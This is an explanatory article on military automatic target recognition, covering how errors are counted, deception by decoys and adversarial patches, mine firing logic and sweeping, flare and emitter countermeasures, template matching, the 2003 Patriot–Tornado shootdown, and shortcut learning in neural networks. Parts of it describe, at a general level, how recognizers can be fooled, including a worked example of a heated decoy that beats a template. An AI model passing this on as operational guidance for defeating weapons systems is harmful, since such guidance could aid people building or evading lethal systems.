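# Military target recognition: from hand-coded signatures to learned recognizers, and whether testing can certify them against deception

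## Target recognition and how its errors are counted

Automatic target recognition is the use of computers to find objects of military interest in sensor data and work out what they are. Missile designers want it because a missile in its last seconds of flight may have to pick out its target with no human watching. Intelligence staffs want it because their aircraft can collect more images than their analysts can look through. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, traces the work back at least to the early 1960s, when engineers already had devices that could locate one image inside a larger one.

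The recognizer is the part of a target recognition system that takes in sensor data and decides whether an object is a target, and of what type. For decades, engineers mostly gave it a hand-coded signature, which describes the target's measurable traits (heat, shape, radar return), or a set of templates, which are stored examples of how the target looks to the sensor. A learned recognizer gets its decision rule from a training program, which fits the rule to images that people have labelled. Both designs make mistakes, and enemies try to cause more of them. Armed forces test weapons before fielding them, so it matters a good deal whether a test can predict how a learned recognizer will perform against someone trying to fool it.

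*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) uses "automatic" only for systems that need no human, such as a missile seeker, and "aided" for those in which the computer marks up an image and an operator makes the final decision. A false alarm from an aided system wastes the operator's time, while one from an automatic system can waste a missile or kill the people in a misidentified vehicle.

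### Detection, classification and identification

Detection means establishing that something worth attention is there. Classification puts it in a broad group, such as tracked or wheeled vehicles. Identification names the type, such as a Soviet-designed T-72 tank rather than an American M1. Ratches adds a step between classification and identification, which is telling a tank from a truck. The military calls this step "recognition", which is confusing because the word also refers to the whole task. He also mentions "fingerprinting", which means picking out an individual vehicle, such as the one used to plant a bomb last week.

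Recognizers perform worse as the task gets finer, so a buyer can infer very little about identification from a detection rate. The word "target" is also ambiguous. A claim to find 90% of targets could mean separating large vehicles from trees and rocks, or separating a particular set of large vehicles from all other vehicles, which Dougherty points out is much harder.

### What the sensors measure

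An ordinary camera records visible light that the scene reflects, so it needs daylight and reasonably clear air. An infrared sensor records heat radiation. Every object emits some, depending on its temperature and surface, and reflects some from the sun, the sky and the ground. A tank that has just driven ten kilometres stands out against a cool field at night. The same tank may look quite different after an hour of rain or when parked in the noon sun, so engineers cannot write down a single infrared signature for a tank.

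Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from an aircraft, collects the echoes along its flight path, and builds an image of the ground from them. It works in any weather, day or night. The brightness of a spot in the image shows how strongly that part of the scene reflected the pulse back to the aircraft, and on a vehicle a few corners and edges tend to return most of the energy. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that even relatively small changes in viewing direction can change which of these reflectors dominate. Two images of the same vehicle can therefore differ greatly, and images of different vehicles can look more alike.

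The viewing direction includes the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which an airborne sensor looks at the ground. This angle changes during any ordinary approach. An aircraft flying 5 kilometres up views a tank at about 15 degrees from 19 kilometres away over the ground, and at about 25 degrees from 11 kilometres away.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most recognizers compute a score that rises as the data more closely resemble a target. Someone sets a threshold, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. A miss is a target that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is anything else that scores above it.

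Dougherty explains the trade-off between misses and false alarms with the example of picking out the boys in a group of boys and girls by height alone. A threshold of 6 feet 3 inches catches 5% of the boys and none of the girls. A threshold of 6 feet 1 inch catches 20% of the boys and 1% of the girls, and a low enough threshold catches 99% of the boys and 90% of the girls. Because the heights of the two groups overlap, no threshold separates them, and lowering it to reduce misses produces more false alarms. Engineers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold on a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, but improving the curve requires a better sensor, a better recognizer or an easier scene.

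Testing on an easier scene is also the simplest way to make a poor recognizer look good. Dougherty remarks that the same height rule would give a far more favourable curve if the boys came from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team.

Measurements from the same study show that false alarms can rise steeply as the threshold is set to catch more targets. Independent evaluators ran several developers' radar algorithms on images withheld from the developers. With the threshold set to catch 90% of targets, the algorithms raised about one false alarm per square kilometre from background clutter. With it set to catch 50%, they raised about one per 50 square kilometres. For an aircraft that images 4,000 square kilometres an hour, the rate Dougherty uses in his worked examples, that would mean about 4,000 false alarms an hour at the first setting and 80 at the second.

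Non-target vehicles were a bigger problem than clutter. At the 90% setting, the algorithms labelled half of them as targets, and when the evaluators counted only vehicles of about the same size as the targets, the share rose to 90%. These results are more than twenty years old and mostly concern algorithms that compared images with stored templates, so they are no guide to how well today's learned recognizers perform. But they show why a test needs many non-target vehicles. Dougherty complained that most testing at the time left them out.

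Ratches reports that false alarms in ground combat can be so numerous that the operator switches the recognition aid off, and that a crew that fires at a false target gives away its position.

How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how rare targets are, which the recognizer does not control. If 10 of 1,000 objects are targets, a recognizer that finds 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other objects will produce 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

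| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other objects | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| All objects | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of some 59 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, if *b* is the share of targets among all objects (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

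When *b* is 0.01, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% without losing any detections.

In its manual on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines recall as the share of actual targets that the model finds, here 90%, and precision as the share of its positive answers that are correct, here 15%. It also defines accuracy as the share of all answers that are correct. The recognizer's accuracy is 95%, but a broken one that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

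On a test set in which half of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same recognizer raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. A laboratory that has collected mainly good images of targets may naturally build a test set rich in them, but the precision measured on that set does not carry over to a battlefield where targets are scarce.

Many systems attach a confidence score to each alarm, often a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such alarms are right. Ratches describes how testers sort the alarms from highest to lowest confidence and work down the list to draw the ROC curve. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score, which turns 0.9 into 0.81, would leave it unchanged. To learn whether 0.9 really means 90%, a tester has to count how many of the alarms that scored about 0.9 were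 targets, and even then the result applies only to the mix of objects in that collection.

### Four ways recognition goes wrong

Decoys, the oldest problem in target recognition, are objects that an enemy builds or places so that a recognizer or a person mistakes them for real targets. A typical decoy is an inflatable tank in a field with a heater inside it, which the enemy uses to cause a false alarm deliberately.

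An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a learned recognizer miss or mislabel an object. A crew might lay a sheet printed with one across the roof of a truck so that the recognizer on a passing drone raises no alarm. Ordinary camouflage is meant to make the truck hard to see, but a patch can be garish, and a person looking at the same picture may easily find the truck.

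A spurious feature is something that accompanies the target in the training data but is not part of the target. If every tank in the training pictures stands on grass and every truck on a road, a recognizer can score well by telling grass from road, but it will then misidentify a tank on a road. Researchers suspect a similar problem in MSTAR, a widely used public collection of radar images of vehicles, whose images come from a single grass field. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that deep networks now score about 99% under the collection's standard conditions, but cautions that this does not prove that a network recognizes the vehicle.

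Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a recognizer learned from and those in which it is used. It occurs when a recognizer trained on pictures of vehicles in summer is used in snow, or when a radar recognizer trained at one depression angle has to work at another. The change can be much less visible. Dougherty describes a program that updated its sensor between development and production, then found that its stored signatures, which had been expensive to collect, gave worse recognition with the new sensor than with the old. That system relied on a signature library, so the problem is not limited to learned recognizers. For learned recognizers, the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, states that a model's scores are valid for operations only if the training data represent the conditions of deployment.

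Spurious features and distribution shift usually come about by accident, whereas decoys and patches are deliberate deception. DoD uses the term "evasion" for deliberate attempts to manipulate or deceive an AI system. But an opponent can also deliberately exploit a weakness that arose by accident from the training data. For example, a commander who finds out that the other side's recognizer does badly on tanks parked among houses can park all his tanks among houses.

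An average detection rate can be misleading when the enemy can change the test conditions. Suppose a recognizer finds 99% of tanks in the open and 9% of tanks under netting, and nine-tenths of the tanks in the test stood in the open. Its detection rate in the test is 90%, which would be a fair forecast for a war with the same mix. But an enemy with enough netting would cover all its tanks, and the recognizer would then find only 9% of them. Testers can look for accidental failures by sampling likely conditions, but to test for deception they must search for the worst conditions an opponent could create, including some that nobody has tried yet.

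### Two kinds of testing, and certification

Military testers divide their work into developmental and operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the same study (DAF is the Department of the Air Force), describes both. Developmental testing helps engineers design the system and checks the components, then the whole system, against the technical specification and the contract. Operational testing checks whether representative users can carry out the mission with the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. For a recognizer, a developmental test might count the errors on ten thousand stored images. An operational test might put an ordinary crew on a range with real vehicles, smoke and a few decoys, and record what they shoot at.

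Traditionally, a system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to developmental testing. A system that passes both is cleared for fielding. In its general instruction on operational testing, DoD (2024) asks for typical military users, realistic combat conditions, and threats and targets like those the system is expected to face.

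The Academies' committee judged that this sequence served most Air Force weapons well for some 70 years but fails for AI. Part of the reason is that a learned model needs retraining as conditions change, and each retraining gives testers a somewhat different model to test. The committee's conclusion is an expert judgment about the procedure and does not rest on a count of recognizers that passed their tests and then failed in the field.

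Certification requires more than passing tests. An authority must officially state that a weapon meets a given standard for a given use, and must answer for that statement. DoD treats certifications as separate sign-offs that draw on test results. It gives safety, airworthiness, interoperability and nuclear certification as examples, but not recognition. Certifying a recognizer would mean stating that its misses and false alarms stay within stated limits under stated conditions. To cover deception, those conditions would have to include what an enemy might do.

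Dougherty recommended something like this in a 2005 study. He proposed that the Air Force set up an independent body to characterize and certify recognizers before anyone bought them, modeled on the facility at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico that tests inertial guidance systems. The comparison is imperfect because an inertial unit measures only its own motion, which gives an enemy few ways to change its errors. A recognizer takes its data from a scene that the enemy has helped to arrange, so its errors in combat may differ from those measured in testing.

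## Hand-coded signatures in weapons: designs, trials and an accident inquiry

Weapons have relied on hand-coded signatures since at least the Second World War, when navies laid mines that responded to a ship's magnetism or noise. Opponents learned to imitate what the mines measured, and designers then changed the rule for detonating. Much the same has happened with heat-seeking missiles, radar-homing missiles and an American anti-tank bomb.

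### Influence mines and the sweeps that imitate ships

An influence mine explodes when a ship comes near it, without contact. The US Navy's *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an old training textbook, lists the conditions that must be met, in order, before the mine fires. First, a clock keeps the battery disconnected for between half a day and 10 days, or for up to 100 days if the mine has a second clock. The circuit to the detonator closes at least three hours later.

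The armed mine then measures the magnetic field around it. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's field, and as the ship moves past, the changing field induces a voltage in a coil of 15,000 to 30,000 turns of fine copper wire. In *NATO JRP Electronic MCM No Phase 1 Report*, a Norwegian survey of sensors for future mines, Selvåg (2006) writes that the disturbance usually lasts 1 to 30 seconds, depending on the ship's speed. Its peak is very small compared with the natural background. The simplest magnetic mines use a pivoting needle and respond only to the size of the change. A mine with a coil can use stricter criteria, such as a minimum rate of change or two pulses of opposite polarity.

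Some mines also have a microphone. The sound must reach a set level and build up at a set rate. The circuit shuts off briefly if the sound rises too fast, as in an explosion, and does not respond if it rises too slowly. Other mines add a sensor for the drop in water pressure under a moving hull, with a circuit that ignores the quicker fluctuations of waves. A ship counter can hold back the detonator until the other conditions have been met a preset number of times.

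Minesweepers counter these mines by producing the same influences without the ship. *Magnetic Minesweeping*, a chapter in a US Navy manual for mine specialists, describes how a minesweeper creates a magnetic field in the water at a safe distance behind it, so that mines react as though a ship were overhead. The companion chapter, *Acoustic Minesweeping*, describes the same method using sound, and adds that a sweep may either detonate a mine or only advance its ship count. The counter therefore protects a mine against sweeping, since a mine set to ignore the first five ships also ignores the first five passes of the sweep. According to the US Navy textbook, firing mechanisms are so complex because they are meant to defeat sweeping.

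*Lightweight influence mine sweeping system for the future Norwegian unmanned MMCM concept* (Fardal and Nakjem, 2020) defines two modes of minesweeping. In Mine Setting Mode, the sweep puts out enough energy to satisfy the mine's triggering logic, which requires the crew to know something about the mine. In Target Simulation Mode, the sweep emulates the particular ship that the navy wants to protect, so that any mine set for that ship will fire. This mode requires only a good imitation of the ship, so it is useful against mines whose triggering logic the crew doesn't know.

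Cleophas, Fardal and colleagues (2021), in *Modular Lightweight Minesweeping II*, report sea trials of a European minesweeping prototype on a German measuring range in August 2020. A boat towed three electromagnetic modules and a low-frequency sound source over sensors on the seabed, about 21 metres down. The acoustic, magnetic and electric signals resembled a ship's and were repeatable, but the source levels were still too low. The team used no real mine and calculated detonations against modelled ships in a computer simulation with a generic mine model. The trial therefore shows how well the equipment imitates a ship, but gives only indirect evidence of whether it would deceive a real mine. Patria, a Finnish partner in that project, has since delivered acoustic sweeps to the Norwegian navy. In a press release carried by ASDNews, *Patria Delivered Advanced Acoustic Minesweeping Systems*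 (2025), the company claims that they outsmart advanced mine algorithms, but gives no test result.

Mine designers have answered with stricter rules. The National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) lists an Italian seabed mine, the MR-80, that responds to magnetic, acoustic and pressure influences, and a similar model, the MP-80, that uses microprocessors to distinguish targets from countermeasures. It also notes that crews must keep changing their sweeping methods as new mine types appear. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Sechan to improve target-detection and fire-control for Navy's underwater mines* (2013), a 2013 US contract covered a multi-sensor firing device whose digital circuits run a detection algorithm that the Navy supplies. This rule is software, so it is easier to change than a needle or a relay.

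Pressure is the hardest influence to copy, because only something about as large as a ship displaces as much water. The National Research Council's *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001) concludes that magnetic and acoustic sweeps do not work on pressure mines, and that navies must hunt them one by one with sonar. However, Fardal and Nakjem report that more than half of the Norwegian waters relevant to mine clearance are unsuitable for hunting. Janes reports renewed interest in sweeping in 2026, after half a century in which navies mostly preferred hunting.

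### Heat-seeking missiles and flares

A heat-seeking missile steers toward a small hot source in the sky. In early designs, such as the American Sidewinder of the 1950s, a mirror focused infrared light onto a detector through a spinning disc with clear and opaque segments. The light from an engine's tailpipe flashed on and off as the segments crossed it. A sunlit cloud covered many segments at once and gave a nearly steady signal, which the electronics discarded. The timing of the flashes showed which side of the missile's axis the source was on, and the fins turned the missile that way.

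The signature was essentially a small, bright source in one band of the infrared, and a burning flare fits that description better than an aircraft does. When the pilot released a flare, the missile tended to follow it because the flare was the stronger source.

Designers then looked for a signature that a flare could not easily copy. Some missiles compared an object's radiation in two infrared bands, because the ratio between them depends on the object's temperature. By Planck's law, an ideal radiator at 800 kelvin (about 530 °C, a reasonable figure for hot engine metal) emits about 2.8 times as strongly at a wavelength of 4 micrometres as at 2. At 2,200 kelvin, roughly the temperature of a magnesium flare, it emits about a fifth as strongly at 4 micrometres as at 2. A missile that measures both bands can therefore reject any source whose ratio of longer-wavelength to shorter-wavelength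 radiation is too low, however bright the source is. Other missiles used the flare's motion, since air drag slows a flare sharply after release while the aircraft flies on.

Flare makers responded with compositions that radiate more like an engine, and with flares that propel themselves for a short distance. Later missiles form an infrared image of the aircraft, so a single bright point no longer has the right shape. Both sides could work out these changes from the same physics. An engineer who knew which two bands a missile compared could calculate what a new flare had to emit, although making a powder that emitted it might take years.

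### Radar-homing missiles and false emitters

An anti-radiation missile homes on the transmissions of an enemy radar. Its receiver measures the frequency, length and spacing of the incoming pulses, and a computer compares the measurements with a library of known radars that intelligence staff have compiled. An invented entry might describe an air-defence radar that transmits between 3.0 and 3.1 gigahertz, in pulses of one microsecond, 1,000 times a second. If all the measurements fall within an entry's limits, the computer labels the source as that radar and checks whether it is on the mission's target list. The missile then steers by comparing how the signal arrives at different parts of its antenna.

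A radar crew can switch off its radar, which caused the American Shrike missile of the Vietnam War to lose its guidance. An emitter decoy lets the radar keep working. The decoy is a transmitter placed some distance from the radar that sends pulses with the same frequency, length and interval, so its signal matches the same library entry. With several transmitters on the air, the missile may steer toward a decoy or an empty spot between them. A crew can also keep a reserve frequency for wartime, and the real radar may then match no entry.

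Designers gave later missiles a way to remember where a signal had come from, in case the radar switched off. The US Navy's AGM-88E adds satellite navigation and a small radar that picks up echoes from the target's metal during the last part of the flight. A transmitter on a tripod no longer meets all the missile's criteria, because a decoy now needs a convincing radar echo as well as a convincing signal. That makes the decoy bulkier and more expensive, but still physically possible to build.

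### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is an American cluster bomb for use against columns of armoured vehicles. DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, an entry in the 1998 annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, describes how it fires. An aircraft drops a dispenser, which opens and releases ten canisters on parachutes. When a canister's radar altimeter detects a preset height, a rocket motor spins the canister and lifts it. Each canister then throws out four projectiles shaped like hockey pucks, 40 in all, each with an infrared sensor. When the sensor detects a vehicle's infrared signature, an explosive charge fires a slug of metal at the heat source without a person approving the shot.

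Other heat sources, such as burning fuel or a heater in a wreck, could draw these projectiles away from real targets. A crew might also let its vehicle cool until it no longer stands out. DOT&E records a plan to improve performance against countermeasures and cooler targets, but does not say which countermeasures worried the Air Force. The plan was to replace the passive sensor, which only received heat, with one that also had an active part, meaning one that sends out a signal and measures what returns. The active part was a laser that registered the step in height at the edge of a vehicle. Burning fuel on flat ground produces heat without the step, but a heated dummy of the right height would produce both, so the change made deception harder without ruling it out.

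The new sensor had performance problems in tests, and the Air Force delayed two phases of trials in which an aircraft would carry it over targets. The report gives no score against heat decoys for either sensor. In 1996 the weapon had been judged effective only when dropped from low altitude, but that finding concerned the dispenser. DOT&E's account shows that the programme knew about the weakness and had a physical reason to expect the laser to help, but it does not show whether or how much the laser helped.

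### Matching images with templates

The weapons above turn a handful of measurements into a decision. An image has thousands of pixels, and what to measure is much less obvious. Engineers in the early 1980s began with contrast. According to Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, a typical program of that time looked for regions that stood out from their surroundings, traced the edges, joined them into a closed outline and computed features of the shape inside, such as its height-to-length ratio. A statistical classifier then compared those features with values from a set of example targets.

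These programs already relied partly on data. Engineers picked the features by intuition but used examples to set the boundaries between classes. In government tests, the programs detected no more than 70% of targets in low clutter and recognized vehicle types little better than chance. They did even worse on targets or surroundings outside the example set.

By the late 1980s developers were turning to templates. The program first finds every region that is about the size of a target and has enough contrast. It then compares the contents of each region with stored pictures of the targets, after adjusting for distance and orientation. A common measure of similarity is the normalized correlation. If *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* in the region, *t*ᵢ the brightness of the same pixel in the template, and *x̄* and *t̄* their averages, then

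*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²].

The value runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two pictures have exactly the same pattern of light and dark. Suppose a crude infrared template of a tank has five pixels in a row, with readings of 1, 3, 8, 3 and 0, where the 8 is the hot engine. The average is 3, so the differences from it are −2, 0, 5, 0 and −3. A region of a new image has readings of 12, 14, 19, 15 and 10. Its average is 14, and its differences are −2, 0, 5, 1 and −4.

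Multiplying the two sets of differences pixel by pixel gives 4, 0, 25, 0 and 12, which add up to 41. The squared differences add up to 38 for the template and 46 for the region, and the square root of 38 × 46 is about 41.8. So *r* is 41 / 41.8, or 0.98. The new image is much brighter than the template overall, but this doesn't affect *r* because the formula subtracts the averages.

The table adds a truck template with readings of 6, 3, 1, 1 and 4, and two attempts at deception.

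| Object in the image | Readings | *r* with tank template | *r* with truck template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 12, 14, 19, 15, 10 | 0.98 | −0.76 |
| Heated decoy | 5, 9, 19, 9, 3 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Tank with its engine covered | 12, 14, 9, 15, 10 | −0.29 | −0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the program labels the first two objects as tanks and misses the third. The decoy scores higher than the real tank because each of the decoy's readings is twice the template's reading plus 3, and that kind of change doesn't affect the score. Anyone who has the template and the formula can work this out on paper, then start building a decoy with the right pattern of heat.

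Ratches and colleagues note that programs usually picked the template with the smallest mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two pictures. If both pictures have an average of zero and squared values that add up to 1, the sum of the squared differences equals 2 − 2*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so the template with the smallest error also has the highest correlation.

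A practical difficulty is the number of templates. A library with one template for every 5 degrees of rotation needs 72 for each vehicle at each depression angle, so ten vehicles at five depression angles would need 3,600. The library would need more to cover open hatches, turned turrets and tarpaulins. For infrared images, it would also have to cover changes in temperature.

### Predicting the image: the MSTAR programme

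In the 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force tried to avoid storing all those pictures. Their programme, Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), developed a recognizer for SAR images that computed what a target should look like when needed. The programme also produced the MSTAR image collection.

The recognizer first found bright regions that might be vehicles. It then used a quick comparison to produce a short list of hypotheses, each a vehicle type and an orientation, such as a T-72 facing north-east. For each hypothesis, it took a detailed three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle and calculated how radar pulses would bounce off its surfaces and return to the aircraft. From this it predicted features such as the positions and strengths of the bright spots. It extracted the same features from the real image and scored how well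 they matched the predictions.

If the agreement was only fair, the program changed the hypothesis. It could rotate the vehicle a few degrees, swing the turret, or assume that a bank of earth hid one side. It repeated the cycle of predicting, extracting, matching and searching until one hypothesis fitted well enough or it stopped and reported no known target.

This approach is attractive because a computer can calculate the echoes from a T-72 with its turret at 40 degrees even if nobody has photographed one in that position. Ratches and colleagues, writing about model-based methods in general, say that target models combined with models of the environment can "presumably" represent any state in which a target can occur. That depends on someone building an accurate model of each enemy vehicle, perhaps without ever having had one to measure. Small errors in the model can move or remove a bright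 spot. A vehicle with no model in the library can at best be reported as unknown.

Predicting the image also doesn't stop an enemy from supplying the predicted features. A corner reflector, made of metal plates at right angles, sends a radar pulse straight back and produces a bright spot much larger than its size would suggest. Armies have used such reflectors in Ukraine. A few in the right places can imitate part of a vehicle's pattern. A search that tolerates hidden parts and odd configurations must accept imperfect matches, which may make a partial imitation more likely to succeed.

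### What three reviews found in cluttered scenes

*Automatic Target Recognition: State of the Art Survey* (Bhanu, 1986) reviewed the field when most programs worked on infrared images. Developers had reported good classification, but on very limited data and with algorithms that made no provision for countermeasures. One comparison Bhanu cites used only 51 small images to rank several methods for separating targets from backgrounds. In practice the programs had been "only partially successful" and raised many false alarms. Bhanu attributed this partly to signatures that did not repeat from one occasion to the next and partly to clutter shaped like the targets. He wanted test collections to include decoys, burning objects, cold targets and partly hidden targets.

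Eleven years later, Ratches and colleagues could draw on the US Army's evaluations of more than 75 systems since the early 1980s. The Army's Night Vision laboratory tested many of these systems on images of a 1:400 scale model landscape, with vehicles, rocks and trees hand-painted to look as they would in infrared. The testers could therefore use the same scenes for systems built years apart. The newer programs, which used templates or models, detected about 80% of targets in low to medium clutter and recognized vehicle types much better than their predecessors, but they still produced many false alarms.

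The laboratory also gave the same images to people and to machines, in fairly benign clutter. These are the average results.

| | Recognition systems | Human observers |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| False alarms per square degree of the scene | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct type, out of three | 70.5% | 66.3% |
| Correct type, out of eight | 28.9% | 58.6% |

The machines found as many targets as the human observers did but raised about 35 times as many false alarms. They identified vehicles about as well as the observers when there were three types to choose from, and half as well when there were eight. In the eight-type test, the machines identified an M60 tank correctly 17% of the time, compared with 77% for the observers. They mistook it for an M163, an anti-aircraft gun on a troop carrier's hull, 19% of the time.

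Heavier clutter worsened performance, cutting one template-matching program's best attainable detection rate by as much as 40% and severely raising its false alarms. The laboratory had no measure of clutter, so trained observers graded each scene as low, medium or high. This matters for certification, because a claim that a system works "in medium clutter" depends on who grades the scenes.

Adding a different kind of sensor helped more than refining the templates. In the Army's first field experiments, combining infrared images with a laser or a short-wavelength radar in some cases cut false alarms about tenfold. A warm rock may resemble a tank in the infrared, but it is less likely to resemble one on radar too. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon has a laser for a similar reason. A decoy builder, however, can match both the heat and the radar echo of a tank.

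Ratches returned to the subject in 2011 and found that programs using templates or models were still the most common. They performed usefully in low to medium clutter but produced unacceptably many false alarms as the clutter grew from medium to high. They worked somewhat better from the air than on the ground, where the background competes more with the targets and distance is harder to judge. He treated camouflage and decoys as further variation that a program would have to handle, and thought full automation might be unattainable. He gave no precise figures, because the current ones were classified.

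Ratches also warned against using computer-generated scenes to fill gaps in a test. When his laboratory ran a recognizer on such scenes, the detection rate was close to the rate on real images, but the false alarm rate was very different. The artificial backgrounds apparently contained different things for the program to mistake for targets.

The 1997 and 2011 reviews share a lead author and a laboratory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. Both concentrate on the Army's problem of finding vehicles from the ground, and neither gives a measured score against decoys. They do establish that template and model matching had serious trouble with ordinary rocks, trees and parked vehicles. There is little reason to trust a recognizer against deliberate lookalikes if it fails against accidental ones.

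### The Patriot rule that matched a Tornado

A hand-coded signature has a great advantage for testers because they can read it. An engineer who knows a mine's conditions can calculate the field and sound that would satisfy them, build a source that produces both, and tow it past the mine. Engineers can design test flares and false emitters in the same way. Testers can also change one measurement at a time and check that the weapon stops firing where the rule implies it should. But anything that meets the rule's conditions will trigger the weapon, including things the rule's writers never considered.

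On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. A Patriot's radar makes it a target for anti-radiation missiles, so its computer has a written rule for recognizing them. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into how the aircraft matched that rule.

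The Patriot computer classified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply from an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which responds to a coded radio signal. The programmed criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began its descent toward its base. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF signal, received no reply and fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

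The inquiry board listed the criteria among eight contributory factors, concluding that they "should have been much tauter" and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. A valid reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the classification. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

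The operators had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused more on generic threats than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004), in a statement to Parliament, likewise listed the wide criteria among several causes and said that no single cause was to blame.

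The accident shows how a broad rule fails, but it does not measure the Patriot's resistance to decoys, because nobody was trying to deceive it. Wide limits protect a battery against missiles that intelligence staff do not expect, but they also take in more aircraft that are not missiles. Tightening the limits to fit Iraq's known weapons would have reduced that danger, but Iraq might have acquired a missile that fell outside them. Writing such a rule involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as setting a threshold. An enemy who knew the criteria could also have sent a cheap drone along a matching path to draw fire.

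The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for a return to its base. Before the war, a tester with those procedures, the battery's position and the Patriot's criteria could in principle have worked out on paper that a returning friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would match the criteria. An inquiry made that comparison only after the accident.

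## Theory: how a learned recognizer decides and why it can be misled

An engineer could read the Patriot's rule and compare it with the flight path of a returning aircraft, but a learned recognizer contains no written rule to read. It is usually a neural network, which turns the brightness values of an image into a score for each type of target through a long series of simple calculations. The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets. How that program works largely determines how an enemy can mislead the network.

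### Training as a search for a low average error

The developers collect *N* images, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and people give each one a label *y*, such as "tank" or "truck". Write *f*(*x*; *θ*) for the network's answer to image *x* when its parameters have the values *θ*. A loss function *L* measures how far that answer is from the label. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

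*θ*\* = arg min over *θ* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *θ*), *y*ᵢ).

A common choice for *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The program starts with random parameters. It then takes a batch of images, calculates for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

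Nobody writes down what a tank is. What people know about tanks enters only through the labels and the choice of images. Developers use this method because the rule they want is hard to define. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that for complex problems people mostly cannot state the intended rule formally, so they have to estimate it from examples. The engineers who measured height-to-length ratios in the 1980s had the same difficulty. But the formula measures only agreement with the labels, and a network can match them for reasons that have nothing to do with tanks.

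### Shortcuts

In this theory, a feature is any single number that a network can calculate from an image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature useful if, on average, it rises and falls with the label. Let *y* be +1 for a tank and −1 for a truck, and let the feature *g* be +1 for grass and −1 for road. If 90% of the tanks stand on grass and 90% of the trucks on a road, the average of *y* × *g* is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Suppose a second feature detects the turret but is wrong for 15% of the vehicles because bushes hide part of them. Its average product with *y* is 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.7.

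In this collection, the grass predicts the label better than the turret does. The loss does not depend on whether a feature belongs to the vehicle, so training gives weight to the grass. It normally gives some weight to the turret too, because the two features give wrong predictions on different images and combining them produces fewer errors than using either alone.

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: the object's shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement.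 When the researchers moved the objects to other corners, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned position.

Developers usually hold back a random share of their images for testing. This shows whether a network has merely memorized the rest, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because whatever links grass to tanks in the training images also links them in the held-back images. To tell the three star-and-moon rules apart, a tester has to think of the link and then break it, for example by changing the objects' sizes or positions.

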